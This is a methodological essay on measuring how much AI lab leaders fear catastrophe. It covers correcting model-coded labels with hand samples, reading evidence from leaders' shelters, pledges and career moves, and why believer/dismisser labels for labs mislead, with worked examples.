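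Researchers often want to explain why labels vary rather than estimate their average, for example by testing whether warnings depend on the audience. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced design-based supervised learning for this. The method uses a random hand-coded sample to correct a model's labels before they enter a regression, and it had low bias on 18 labelling tasks. It assumes that all the documents exist from the start. A sample drawn in June can't correct a model's errors on statements made after a major incident in July, so researchers who keep adding statements also need to keep hand-coding some of the new ones.

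Both methods depend on good hand labels. If the coders reach a kappa of only 0.52, the correction may replace the model's errors with theirs. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) extends the method to imperfect labels, but it is better to clarify the codebook first. The coders must also work without seeing the model's answers. In an experiment with 350 people, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* found that coders who saw a model's suggestions often adopted them and became more confident, but didn't work faster. The model then appeared more accurate than it was, because the researchers compared it with labels it had influenced. In the example above, coders who copied the model would shrink the 8-point gap and leave the estimate too high.

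A model's error can differ from one leader to another, so applying the same correction to everyone can leave false differences between them. Suppose a model marks 40% of one leader's passages as concerned and 28% of another's, but hand coding shows that the true share is 26% for both. The model's figure is 14 points too high for the first leader and 2 points too high for the second, an average of 8. Subtracting 8 points from each would give 32% and 20%, a 12-point gap caused entirely by the model's errors. The researcher therefore needs a random hand-coded sample for each leader, and for each audience if the study also compares audiences.

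Those samples soon become as large as the dataset. Ten leaders giving twelve answers a year for four years would produce 480 answers, which one person could code in 24 hours at three minutes each. In the tests of LLM hacking, using 1,000 human labels alone reduced wrong conclusions to about 20%, which was better on average than any method that added a model. The statistical corrections controlled false findings well but missed many more real differences.

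In a study of lab leaders, people should probably code every sampled answer. A language model is more useful at the earlier step of searching hundreds of hours of transcripts for answers about AI's future, as long as someone also reads a random sample of what it rejected.

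## Inferring beliefs from personal actions

Careful coding can establish what a leader said, but the leader may have risked or given up nothing by saying it. Leaders' choices about their own money, time, safety and careers can reveal more about their beliefs, because they bear the consequences themselves. A lab's safety budget is a different kind of evidence, since the money belongs to shareholders and many people help decide how to spend it.

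An action, however expensive, is evidence that a leader fears AI only if that fear makes people more likely to take it. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed that a degree that taught nothing useful could still help employers judge a job applicant's ability, but only if able students found it easier to complete than others did. Buying a $50 million yacht isn't evidence that a leader fears AI, because that fear doesn't make anyone more likely to buy one.

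As with signatures, the strength of the evidence from a personal act depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the act is if the leader fears catastrophe than if the leader doesn't. Analysts who don't consider how likely the act is without that fear will mistake ordinary behavior for signs of fear, because rich people who fear catastrophe do most of the same things as other rich people.

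### Shelters barely move the odds

Suppose, using invented figures, that 40% of AI leaders who fear catastrophe own a shelter, and so do 30% of equally rich people who don't fear it. An analyst who starts out thinking a leader is equally likely to be in either group would put the chance that the leader fears catastrophe at about 57% after learning that the leader owns a shelter, or about 46% after learning that the leader doesn't.

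| Invented figures | Fear catastrophe | Don't fear it | Likelihood ratio | Chance the leader fears catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owns a shelter | 40% | 30% | 0.40 ÷ 0.30 = 1.33 | 57% |
| Owns no shelter | 60% | 70% | 0.60 ÷ 0.70 = 0.86 | 46% |

Nobody has measured the real rates. The closest figure is a guess by LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman about how many people have what he calls "apocalypse insurance". BBC's *Tech billionaires seem to be doom prepping* gives his estimate as about half of the super-wealthy, while IMD's *What tech's survivalist billionaires should be doing instead* gives it as more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires. The term is also loose, since Hoffman has said that "buying a house in New Zealand" is code for the same thing.

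Even a rough base rate is useful because it limits how much evidence owning a shelter can provide. If half of unconcerned billionaires own one, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, even if every concerned leader owns one. Ownership would then raise a 50% probability that a leader is concerned to 67% at most. For much stronger evidence, a researcher needs actions that unconcerned people rarely take.

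Rich people have many reasons besides AI to prepare for a catastrophe. The Billfold's *Prepping For The Apocalypse When You Have a Lot of Money* (2017) quotes a worry that the country might "turn against the wealthy". According to RTÉ, a group of very wealthy men asked the writer Douglas Rushkoff whether climate change or biological warfare was the greater risk. Demand for luxury bunkers also grew before ChatGPT was released. The bunker maker Rising S told Business Insider in 2021 that customers had commissioned 200 of its 232 high-end bunkers in the previous five years.

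Fear of AI may not make someone more likely to own a shelter. A bunker might help its owner survive a pandemic or a riot, but it would be little use against a superintelligent AI trying to kill everyone. Leaders who mainly fear misalignment might therefore see less point in owning one than unconcerned leaders do. Suppose 25% of them own shelters, compared with 30% of unconcerned leaders. If we initially thought there was a 50% chance that a leader was afraid, learning that they owned a shelter would lower it to 45%.

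### Altman's supplies

In 2016, when he ran Y Combinator, Altman told The New Yorker that he had guns, gold, potassium iodide, antibiotics, batteries, water, gas masks from the Israeli military and "a big patch of land in Big Sur I can fly to". *Sam Altman's OpenAI ouster and dramatic return could forecast even greater success* (Hagy, 2023) repeats the list. These preparations are weaker evidence of his beliefs about AI risk than they look, because none of them seems aimed at AI. Potassium iodide protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine, and antibiotics treat bacterial infections.

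Altman did mention AI in the same interview, as one of the ways his friends thought the world might end. In Hagy's retelling, AI uprisings push nations into fights over scarce resources, while Business Insider lists an AI attack and a nuclear war over resources as separate scenarios. A coder relying on Hagy might attribute to Altman a theory that AI would cause wars, which he may never have held.

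Soon after the profile, he told Business Insider that Big Sur was his favourite place anyway, that survival gear appealed to "little boy survival fantasies", and that he did it for fun and didn't expect to use any of the gear. He may have been playing down an embarrassing story, but the hobby explanation is easy to believe because the supplies would have been a small expense for him. He owned five cars at the time, Hagy notes, including two McLarens. He also wrote that most of his friends didn't think the world would really end, only that there was "some tiny amount of tail risk worth planning for", so people can stock up on gas masks while thinking they will almost certainly never need them.

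Altman has since distinguished these preparations from fear of AI. At a Wall Street Journal event in October 2023, he said he had "structures" but not a bunker, and that none of it would help "if AGI goes wrong". On Theo Von's podcast in 2025, he described heavily reinforced underground concrete basements, which Ammon News' *OpenAI CEO reveals his safety plan amid 'people dropping bombs again'* reports in the context of war. The 2023 remark is better evidence of his beliefs than the basements are, because it implies that he thinks AI could go wrong in a way that no shelter would survive. However, it belongs with his other statements rather than with his actions.

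A coder also shouldn't count the guns, the gold and the gas masks as separate pieces of evidence, because all three probably come from one hobby. Multiplying three ratios of 1.33 would give 2.37 and raise a 50% probability to 70%.

### Zuckerberg's shelter

In December 2023, Wired reported that Zuckerberg was building an underground shelter of about 5,000 square feet on his estate in Kauai, Hawaii, with its own energy and food supplies. Smith (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg insists the 5,000-square-foot underground structure in his secret Hawaii compound*, adds that the plans included an escape hatch and what appeared to be a blast-resistant door. Workers on the site had to sign non-disclosure agreements.

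When TIME asked about the shelter's purpose, a spokesperson for Zuckerberg replied that Kauai County encourages homeowners to build shelters. The county has offered a tax break for hurricane-resistant safe rooms for about two decades. According to The Express Tribune's *Mark Zuckerberg clarifies rumors about underground bunker in Hawaii* (2024), Zuckerberg told Bloomberg a year later that the space was "like a basement", and he also called it a hurricane shelter. The tax break can hardly have mattered to him, but hurricanes are a real danger on Kauai, which Hurricane Iniki devastated in 1992. The shelter's food, energy supply and size suggest preparation for more than a night of bad weather, perhaps for a long power cut or civil unrest, but they don't point to AI in particular.

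The secrecy counts against the idea that he built the shelter to impress people. It doesn't suggest he was hiding a fear, since the agreements covered painters and carpenters across the whole compound.

Headlines about the price of Mark Zuckerberg's Kauaʻi estate exaggerate how much he gave up. The reporter who investigated the estate for Wired estimated total spending at probably more than $300 million by July 2025, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Investigative reporter delves into Mark Zuckerberg's land holdings on Kauaʻi* (2025). That figure covers two mansions, a gym, several pools and tree houses as well as the shelter. Fortune (2026) puts the land at more than 2,300 acres. Nobody has published the cost of the shelter alone, so it should be left blank. For someone worth $200 billion, spending $300 million is like someone with $100,000 spending $150.

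Shelters are probably a bad measure of how much lab leaders fear AI. Ranking leaders by shelters would put Zuckerberg above Amodei, who has no publicly known bunker but has put the chance of a terrible outcome at 25%. Zuckerberg might be more frightened than he admits, but that is a much less likely explanation for the ranking than a bad measure.

### Sutskever's bunker

In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told colleagues, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," according to people who were present and spoke to the journalist Karen Hao for her book *Empire of AI*. NDTV reports that a confused colleague interrupted him when he began a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker", and that he raised the idea more than once. The repetition makes it less likely that the remark was a passing joke. The BBC notes that it is unclear who he meant by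 "we".

Sutskever's talk of a bunker belongs among statements, because there is no sign that OpenAI built anything. The reason he gave matters more than the word "bunker". Hetzner and Ivanova (2025), in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, explain that he expected governments everywhere to want such a powerful technology, so its scientists would need protection. He was apparently afraid of what people would do to get AGI. The codebook puts conflict between states under "other", so his fear is recorded there and nothing is recorded under misalignment. A researcher at the meeting said Sutskever belonged to a group who believed that AGI would bring about "a rapture", but that is a colleague's interpretation and shouldn't be entered in Sutskever's row as his own view.

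### Giving money away

Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that he and Anthropic's other co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*, cites a Forbes estimate that each of the seven is worth $3.7 billion. By that estimate, the pledge is worth 7 × $3.7 billion × 0.80 = $20.7 billion, and each founder would keep $740 million.

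The pledge is a much bigger sacrifice than a shelter, but it reflects a different fear. Amodei announced it in the part of his essay about economic disruption, just before warning of a concentration of wealth "that will break society". Fortune (2026) reports that he has said elsewhere that he is "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power is concentrating in the AI industry. The pledge therefore supports coding his concerns as power concentration and, under "other", inequality. It is only weak evidence about whether he expects AI to kill anyone.

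People with very different views of AI have made similar promises. Zuckerberg and Musk both signed the Giving Pledge, whose members promise to give most of their wealth to charity, more than ten years ago, before either ran a frontier lab. Religious belief, reputation, tax relief on donated shares and ordinary generosity could all lead someone to make such a promise. Fore writes that critics of the Giving Pledge have complained that most signatories have yet to follow through, so a dataset needs to record money promised and money paid separately.

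Fear of extinction might even make it easier to pledge money for later, because a founder who expected everyone to die within ten years would lose almost nothing by doing so. The choice of recipient would be better evidence of the founder's beliefs than the amount. Few people who were unconcerned about the risk would give $1 billion this year to research on controlling AI.

### Leaving a lab to start another

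Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research when he left at the end of 2020. He, his sister Daniela and several colleagues founded Anthropic the following year. They gave up senior jobs at a leading lab two years before ChatGPT showed how much money such companies could make. Their later fortunes don't reduce the risk they took, because what matters is how much they expected to lose when they left. But they may not have expected to lose much, since well-known AI researchers could easily raise money or find another job.

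Ambition, a quarrel with Altman or a disagreement about research strategy would each explain Amodei's departure from OpenAI. On Lex Fridman's podcast in November 2024, Amodei denied that the group had left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or because they objected to selling products. He said they disagreed over how to do these things responsibly, and that it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision. If that is right, the departure shows that he distrusted the people running OpenAI. It doesn't show how large he thought the danger was, because he could have distrusted them whether he put the risk at 2% or 40%.

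Sutskever took a bigger risk with his career. According to Hao's book, as Hetzner and Ivanova summarise it, he and the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, were largely behind the board's removal of Altman in November 2023. Altman returned within a week, and both of them left OpenAI within a year. Yet they reportedly complained that Altman put paying the bills ahead of transparency, a complaint that an employee of any company might make about its chief executive. Sutskever then founded his own AI company, Safe Superintelligence.

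Musk, who had broken with OpenAI years earlier, incorporated xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the pause letter he signed came out, and announced the company in July. He was therefore already preparing to build when he asked others to stop, although critics often say he started xAI after signing. That could be cynical, but someone who wanted a pause and doubted that anyone would agree to one might do the same. At the launch he said he would pause advanced AI if he could but didn't think it was realistic.

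Musk's founding of xAI is weak evidence for or against his fear of AI, though the judge in his lawsuit found the combination ironic. Rivalry with OpenAI, profit and a wish to control the technology himself would all have led him to start the company whether or not he was afraid.

Amodei, Sutskever and Musk all fell out with people at OpenAI and went on to run AI companies. Fear of AI in the wrong hands and a desire to be in charge would explain this pattern equally well.

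### Would someone who feared extinction stop?

Many people find it absurd that someone could expect a technology to threaten humanity and still build it, so they take continued building as proof that the fear is fake. Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not be 'Mature' Enough for Advanced AI* describes Amodei's warnings about superintelligence and then remarks, "His company will continue to develop AI, by the way."

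The argument assumes that stopping would make the leader or the world safer, which a leader may not believe. Suppose two leaders expect rivals to continue whether or not their own labs stop, and make these invented estimates of the chance of catastrophe.

| | Leader who thinks the lab helps | Leader who thinks the lab adds to the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Own lab stops, rivals continue | 20% | 20% |
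| Own lab continues too | 18% | 22% |
| Every lab stops | 2% | 2% |

Both are very worried and have reason to support a joint halt, but only the second has reason to stop alone. Amodei seems to be in the first position. He calls the transition to powerful AI "inevitable" in the opening of his January essay, quoted by Gizmodo, and Big Technology reports that he hopes Anthropic's size will help him influence the industry. A leader could also carry on without contradiction if they think stopping would change nothing because rivals would replace the lost work within months.

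Leaders might also accept a serious risk for the benefits. Someone who sees a 10% chance of disaster and a 90% chance of curing most diseases could decide to take the risk. Other people may reasonably object to being exposed to it, but the decision doesn't show that the person didn't believe the 10% estimate.

The critics still have a point, because leaders benefit from accepting the argument for continuing. The two leaders in the table differ by only four percentage points in an estimate nobody can check, yet a difference that small determines whether a leader can keep a fortune and a place in history with a clear conscience. It would be surprising if that never affected the estimate. Several leaders may also each believe that their lab is the safest, and at most one of them can be right. This gives more reason to doubt what leaders say about their own lab's effect on the risk than to doubt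 that they think the risk is large, since a leader who wasn't worried about the risk wouldn't need to justify continuing.

Continuing to build AI can't distinguish the more concerned leaders in a dataset from the less concerned ones. The dataset includes only people with authority over a frontier lab, so all of them are building, whether concerned or not, and the likelihood ratio within the sample is 1. Anyone who quit out of fear is no longer in the sample. Hinton left Google and Coxon resigned from Anthropic for this reason, though neither had the authority to shut down a lab.

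If a leader continues their work, it can't be true that they think the risk is high, think their work increases it, and care more about that than about the rewards. An interviewer could learn more by asking what would convince the leader that their lab was making things worse, and whether they would then resign. A researcher could later check whether the leader kept to their answer.

### Coding an action

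The coder should record each act in its own row and measure what the leader gave up against their wealth and options at the time. The row should have separate cells for the date of the act and the date it became known. The coder should also note whether the leader acted publicly, since a sacrifice may improve the leader's reputation, but only once people know about it.

An explanation given at the time of the act deserves more weight than one given years later, when the leader knows how things turned out and what critics have said. Even an early explanation is only a statement, so it goes in a separate column from the act. The coder should write down the rival explanations for the act before estimating the likelihood ratio, because they are easy to overlook afterward.

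| Act | Date | Cost to the leader | Public at the time? | When explained | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's supplies and land | By 2016 | Small for a wealthy investor | He told a magazine | Same year, after the profile | Hobby; pandemic or nuclear war; he likes Big Sur |
| Zuckerberg's shelter | By December 2023 | Unknown; the whole estate cost about $300 million | No, until Wired's report | Afterwards | Hurricanes; unrest; privacy; minor tax relief |
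| Sutskever's bunker remark | 2023 | None, as he only proposed it | No; published in 2025 | At the time | Conflict over AGI; a way to motivate staff |
| The Amodeis' departure | End of 2020 | Senior jobs, with good alternatives | Yes | Most fully in 2024 | Ambition; distrust of Altman; research strategy |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | Unknown; in Amodei's essay by January 2026 | 80% of their wealth, once paid | Yes | In the same essay | Inequality; generosity; reputation; tax relief |
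| Musk's founding of xAI | March 2023 | Time and money, in return for control | Announced in July 2023 | At the launch | Rivalry with OpenAI; profit; control |

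## From individual leaders to labs: why believer and dismisser labels fail

Statements, signatures and shelters are evidence about individual people, but most comparisons of AI companies need one record per lab. Analysts often produce one by calling a lab a "believer" or a "dismisser" based on what its best-known leader has said about catastrophe. This leaves out the views of other leaders, and at some companies including them would change the label.

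### Whose views count

Researchers can combine leaders' views in at least four reasonable ways. The simplest is to use only the chief executive's view, which makes sense if the question is who can stop a release. Averaging the leaders' views uses more of the evidence, although no lab makes decisions that way. Using the most concerned leader's view suits a study of whether anybody senior would raise the alarm. For predicting what a lab will do, the best rule is probably to weight leaders' views by their authority over research and budget, but outsiders have to guess the weights.

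The table below scores leaders of three companies for the first half of 2025 on the same scale as before, from 0 (least concerned) to 4 (most concerned). The scores cover misalignment and misuse but not power concentration. They are illustrative, and a real study would need two coders. Most of the statements come from Lovely's compilation and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies' safety practices.

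| Leader | Dated statements | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google | February 2025: "The biggest risk could be missing out" | 1 |
| Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind | October 2023: AI's risks are as serious as climate change. 2025: deception by AI is "incredibly dangerous" | 3 |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | 2011: 5–50% chance of extinction from "badly done" AI. May 2023: signed the extinction statement | 3 |
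| Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta | 2016: fear of an AI takeover is "more hysterical" than valid. 2024: deception is among "longer-term theoretical risks" | 1 |
| Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist of Meta | October 2024: existential worries are "complete B.S." | 0 |
| Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft | February 2023: runaway AI would be "a real problem". June 2023: "not at all worried" about AGI arriving | 1 |
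| Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI | May 2023: signed the extinction statement. September 2023: his book *The Coming Wave* argued for containing AI | 3 |
| Kevin Scott, chief technology officer of Microsoft | May 2023: signed the extinction statement | 2 |
| Eric Horvitz, chief scientific officer of Microsoft | May 2023: signed the extinction statement | 2 |

Scott and Horvitz get a 2 because a signature alone is compatible with almost any level of concern. Bill Gates also signed, but Lovely notes that he has held no formal role at Microsoft since 2020, so he isn't in the table.

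| Rule | Google | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive only | 1 (Pichai) or 3 (Hassabis) | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 2.3 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Most concerned leader | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Weighted by authority | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

If a score of 2 or more makes a company a believer, Meta is a dismisser under every rule. Microsoft is a believer under two rules and a dismisser under the other two. Google's label depends on whether the researcher treats Pichai, who ran the whole company, or Hassabis, who ran the lab, as the chief executive.

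The weights are guesses. For Google, Pichai gets 80% of the authority over the budget and Hassabis 20%. Pichai gets 10% of the authority over research, Hassabis 70% and Legg 20%. Counting budget and research equally gives Pichai 45%, Hassabis 45% and Legg 10%, so the score is 0.45 × 1 + 0.45 × 3 + 0.10 × 3 = 2.1. The score would be 1.4 based on budget alone and 2.8 based on research alone. The weights for Meta are 80% for Zuckerberg and 20% for LeCun, and those for Microsoft are 50% for Nadella, 30% for Suleyman, 15% for Scott and 5% for Horvitz.

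Google's result also depends heavily on how a coder weighs one of Pichai's remarks. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high" and that he was optimistic because he expected humanity to rise to the challenge. A coder who gave that remark more weight than his comment about missing out could score him 3, and Google would then score 3 under every rule.

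The Microsoft statements were about two years old by 2025. When Nadella told WIRED he was not worried about AGI, he was explaining that the industrial revolution had come much too late to the part of the world where he grew up, and that he wanted AI to bring abundance to everyone. That is a reason to want AI quickly, but it doesn't establish how dangerous he thinks it is. In September 2026 he backed Amodei's proposals for pacing AI development, so the score of 1 may be out of date.

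A company's label can change when someone joins or leaves, even if nobody changes their mind. Microsoft's leaders other than Suleyman average 1.7 across three people, which would make the company a dismisser. When he joined in 2024, the average rose to 2.0 and Microsoft became a believer. At Google DeepMind, a rule based on the lab's chief executive would now rest on almost no evidence, because so little is on record from its new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu.

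Rating a company by its most concerned leader makes companies with more leaders on record look more concerned, even if their leaders are no more worried on average. Suppose each leader at every company has an independent 20% chance of being very worried. The chance that at least one is very worried is 1 − 0.8² = 36% at a company with two leaders on record and 1 − 0.8⁶ = 74% at a company with six.

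Meta's label is the same under every combining rule, but it depends on how catastrophe is defined. LeCun and Zuckerberg have both warned about power concentration. If the scores included it, LeCun's score might rise from 0 to 3 and Zuckerberg's from 1 to 2. Meta's average would then rise from 0.5 to 2.5, higher than Google's in the table.

### How a two-way label goes wrong

Any single label for Google misdescribes at least one of its leaders. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind's leaders regularly discuss extreme risks in interviews, while Google's leaders don't. In 2025, Hassabis told Lex Fridman that it was unclear how controllable superintelligence would be. For an AI summit in India in 2026, Pichai described the risks mainly as a digital divide and changes to people's jobs.

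Mistral, the French AI company, looks like the clearest dismisser of all, but that label leaves out a risk that its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, does see. He said in February 2026 that warnings about extreme risks were often "distraction tactics", and he has called the pursuit of AGI a "pseudo-religious endeavor". But he also said that the biggest risk in the near future was AI's massive influence on how people think and vote. If he means that a few companies would have that influence, he is afraid of power concentration.

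OpenAI's label depends on the year. Altman would have been labelled a believer in 2015, possibly a dismisser in 2025, and a believer again by the summer of 2026. The Future of Life Institute, summarizing evidence up to 3 June 2026, wrote that his communications had become slightly more optimistic, but that description was out of date within two months.

Alibaba Cloud's leaders rarely discuss catastrophic risk in public, and DeepSeek is silent about it, so a coder who has to label either company a believer or a dismisser is guessing. Most analysts would probably call both dismissers, treating a lack of data as evidence of dismissal.

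The label "believer" covers Amodei's serious worry about the danger but not his confidence that people can manage it and that his company can help. People who hear that Anthropic's leaders are believers may therefore expect the company to stop if the danger grows. In February 2026, however, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for handling dangerous models. According to the Institute, the new version replaced binding commitments, including one on pausing, with recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone. A worried leader could still make that change if they saw little use in stopping alone.

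Musk's alarm is a poor guide to how xAI behaves. He has warned about AI for more than a decade, and in October 2024 he put the chance that it "goes bad" at 10% to 20%. He also controls the company, so xAI would count as a believer under any sensible rule for combining leaders' views. But the Institute reports that xAI doesn't share information about extreme risks, and the Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. They gave the company an F for existential safety and ranked it seventh of nine overall. In 2024 Musk personally supported California's Senate Bill 1047, yet the Institute found no public position from xAI on New York's RAISE Act, the EU's AI Act or California's later AI safety law.

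Musk may be sincere despite this contrast, since he may pay little attention to how xAI manages safety. The Institute also admits that it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice, so xAI may do more than it discloses. But anyone predicting xAI's safety work from Musk's fears would have expected much better than reviewers found, so a dataset needs to record the owner's beliefs separately from the lab's actions.

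### What the AI Safety Index measures

The Future of Life Institute's index is the closest to a ready-made measure for whole labs. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies, not including Microsoft, and has 37 indicators in six areas. One indicator, "Extreme-Risk Transparency & Engagement", measures whether a company and its leaders publicly recognise that AI could cause a catastrophe and communicate about it proactively and with evidence. Catastrophe here includes mass casualties and disruption of society as well as extinction.

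The Institute's staff collect blog posts, testimony, interviews and signed statements for this indicator. They exclude technical papers, documentation for individual models and formal safety frameworks, which other indicators cover. They assess how often, how specifically and how prominently leaders talk about catastrophe.

By those criteria, a leader who constantly repeats warnings he doesn't believe does well, while a terrified leader who says nothing does badly. That is reasonable for the Institute's purpose, because it wants companies to help society prepare by telling the public what they know about the dangers. The Institute doesn't claim to have measured what anyone privately thinks, and using the indicator as a score for belief would be a mistake.

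The indicator has no published score anyway. Reviewers from a panel of seven experts read the evidence and give each company one letter grade for the whole area of information sharing and public messaging, which contains ten indicators. The other nine include whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its chatbot, whether it answered the Institute's survey and how it lobbies on safety laws. Each reviewer decides how much each indicator matters, and not every reviewer grades every area. The Institute averages their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential.

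xAI and Alibaba Cloud both received a D in this area. Musk has told a courtroom that AI could kill everyone, while Alibaba's leaders hardly mention the subject, so the shared grade plainly doesn't mean that their leaders are equally worried.

A reviewer's choice of weights can greatly change the grade of a company like xAI. Suppose a reviewer gives Musk's warnings an A (4.0) and xAI's other nine indicators an average of 0.5. If the warnings count for 10% of the grade, the result is 0.10 × 4.0 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.85, roughly a D. If they count for 40%, the result is 0.40 × 4.0 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 1.9, roughly a C.

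The grading scale also favours one side of the debate. It places a company whose messaging "downplays risks" near the bottom, even if its leader has studied the evidence and concluded that the risk is low. Another of the ten indicators records whether companies endorsed the superintelligence statement, which the Institute organised. One of the reviewers, David Krueger, initiated the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, which the Institute lists as evidence. None of this is hidden, and many people would agree that a leader who plays down a real danger deserves a poor grade. But a measure of belief has to record sincere scepticism and sincere pessimism without grading one above the other.

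Mistral came last and rejected the framework, telling AFP that it didn't suit the company's approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. It was also one of four companies that didn't answer the survey. This may reflect its attitude to the Institute, but it is weak evidence of how likely Mensch thinks a catastrophe is.

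The evidence sheets are more useful to researchers than the grades because they list each leader's quotes with links. Researchers still need to check the quotes against the original sources. The sheets date Hassabis's comparison with climate change to 2024, although the Guardian published it in October 2023. They cite *The Adolescence of Technology* for Amodei's 25% figure, which he gave on stage four months before he published the essay. They cite Pichai's interview with Fridman as evidence of Pichai's enthusiasm about self-improving AI, but omit his remark about the underlying risk.

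The sheets also change when people leave. In the Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute quoted LeCun's view that researchers should have some hint of a design smarter than a house cat before worrying about superintelligence. He left Meta in November 2025, and the next edition dropped the quote. That edition also added statements by Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's superintelligence work, including a 2025 paper, written before he joined Meta, in which he and two co-authors warned that rogue actors could use AI to engineer biological weapons. Meta's leaders would therefore appear more concerned in the later edition, mainly because the leaders had changed.

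### What wrong labels cost

Even random mistakes in labels make real differences between labs look smaller. Suppose believers send 60% of their major models to outside testers before release and dismissers send 50%, a true difference of 10 points. A coder labels the labs and gets 80% of the labels in each group right. The labs labelled believers average 0.80 × 60 + 0.20 × 50 = 58%, and those labelled dismissers average 0.80 × 50 + 0.20 × 60 = 52%, so the researcher finds a difference of only 6 points.

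The general formula is:

observed difference = true difference × (share of believer labels that are correct + share of dismisser labels that are correct − 1)

If 80% of the labels in each group are correct, the observed difference between believer and dismisser labs is 0.6 times the true difference, whatever outcome is measured. If only half are correct, the observed difference is zero. At 80%, a true difference of 10 points appears as 6, which takes about (10 ÷ 6)² = 2.8 times as many labs to detect, and there are only about ten frontier labs in the world.

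If a coder recognises 80% of believers and 80% of dismissers, but one type is rare, fewer than 80% of the labels for that type will be correct. Suppose eight of ten labs are believers and two are dismissers. On average, the coder labels 6.4 of the believers correctly and 1.6 as dismissers, and labels 1.6 of the dismissers correctly and 0.4 as believers. So 94% of the believer labels are correct (6.4 ÷ 6.8), but only 50% of the dismisser labels are (1.6 ÷ 3.2). If believers and dismissers actually differ by 10 points on some outcome, the labelled groups will differ by only 4.4 points on average.

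The formula holds only if coding mistakes are unrelated to the outcome. Coders often know how a lab behaves, which can influence how they interpret its leaders' statements. A coder who knows about xAI's safety record may read Musk's warnings as posturing, and may take a vague remark from the head of a careful lab as sincere worry. Such mistakes can make a difference appear where none exists.

The next example has four believers and four dismissers, and each group averages 50 on a measure of safety practice. The coder labels six of the eight correctly but mislabels a believer with a poor record as a dismisser and a dismisser with a good record as a believer.

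| | Believers | Average | Dismissers | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True types | 60, 60, 40, 40 | 50 | 60, 60, 40, 40 | 50 | 0 |
| Coder's labels | 60, 60, 60, 40 | 55 | 60, 40, 40, 40 | 45 | 10 |

A study based on these labels would report that worried leaders run safer labs. Hiding the labs' safety records from the people who code the statements would prevent much of this bias, as would removing names from the passages before they are coded.

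With so few labs, changing a single label can also reverse the result. Suppose four believers score 70, 50, 45 and 43, and four dismissers score 54, 50, 46 and 42. Believers average 52 and dismissers 48, so believers are ahead by 4 points. If the lab that scored 70 has a label that depends on the combining rule, as Google's does, another researcher could reasonably call it a dismisser. The three remaining believers would then average 46 and the five dismissers 52.4, putting dismissers ahead by 6.4 points.

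The Institute's overall scores show a milder version of this problem with real companies. Excluding the three Chinese companies, Anthropic (2.66), OpenAI (2.28) and xAI (0.65) can be counted as believers, and Meta (1.32) and Mistral (0.33) as dismissers. Believers lead by an average of 0.64 points if Google DeepMind (2.01) is labelled a dismisser based on Pichai's views. The lead grows by about two-thirds, to 1.08, if the company is labelled a believer based on Hassabis's. Neither figure fairly tests whether belief affects practice, because companies get some credit in the overall scores when their leaders talk about the danger.

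### A belief profile for each leader and a stated rule for each lab

A better record has a separate belief profile for each leader, with ranges and dates. Researchers combine the profiles only when a question requires one answer per lab. They choose the main rule for combining them before looking at the results, explain why it suits the question, and also report the answer under every other rule a reasonable critic might prefer.

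Anthropic and Meta are useful to compare because most people would call Anthropic a believer and Meta a dismisser. The table shows their chief executives' profiles in November 2026.

| Dimension | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10–25% for a civilisation-scale catastrophe (October 2023); 25% that things go "really, really badly" (September 2025) | No figure. Fear of an AI takeover is "more hysterical" than valid (2016) |
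| Severity | Up to the scale of civilisation; the share that would be extinction is unknown | Unknown |
| Timing | 90–95% sure of extremely capable AI within ten years (2026); no date for catastrophe | No existential risk from work planned for the next year (April 2024); nothing since |
| Cause | Misalignment, misuse and power concentration; the last worries him more than misuse (January 2026) | An untrustworthy government or company with very strong AI; worry about biological weapons "makes a lot of sense" (2024) |
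| Solvability | Good odds if people act carefully (January 2026); one or two more years of alignment work would help greatly (September 2026) | People made planes first and flight safety followed (2016); customers and liability will discipline labs (September 2026) |
| Confidence | Low in exact figures | Unknown |

Zuckerberg's column has more gaps, and several of its entries are old. Only his views on solvability are reasonably well documented, and they have been fairly consistent for a decade. In 2016 he argued that nobody would have built a plane if people had insisted on safety first. He seems to expect engineers to fix problems as they appear, which is different from expecting no problems. "Dismisser" fits his 2016 remark about a takeover much better than it fits the whole column.

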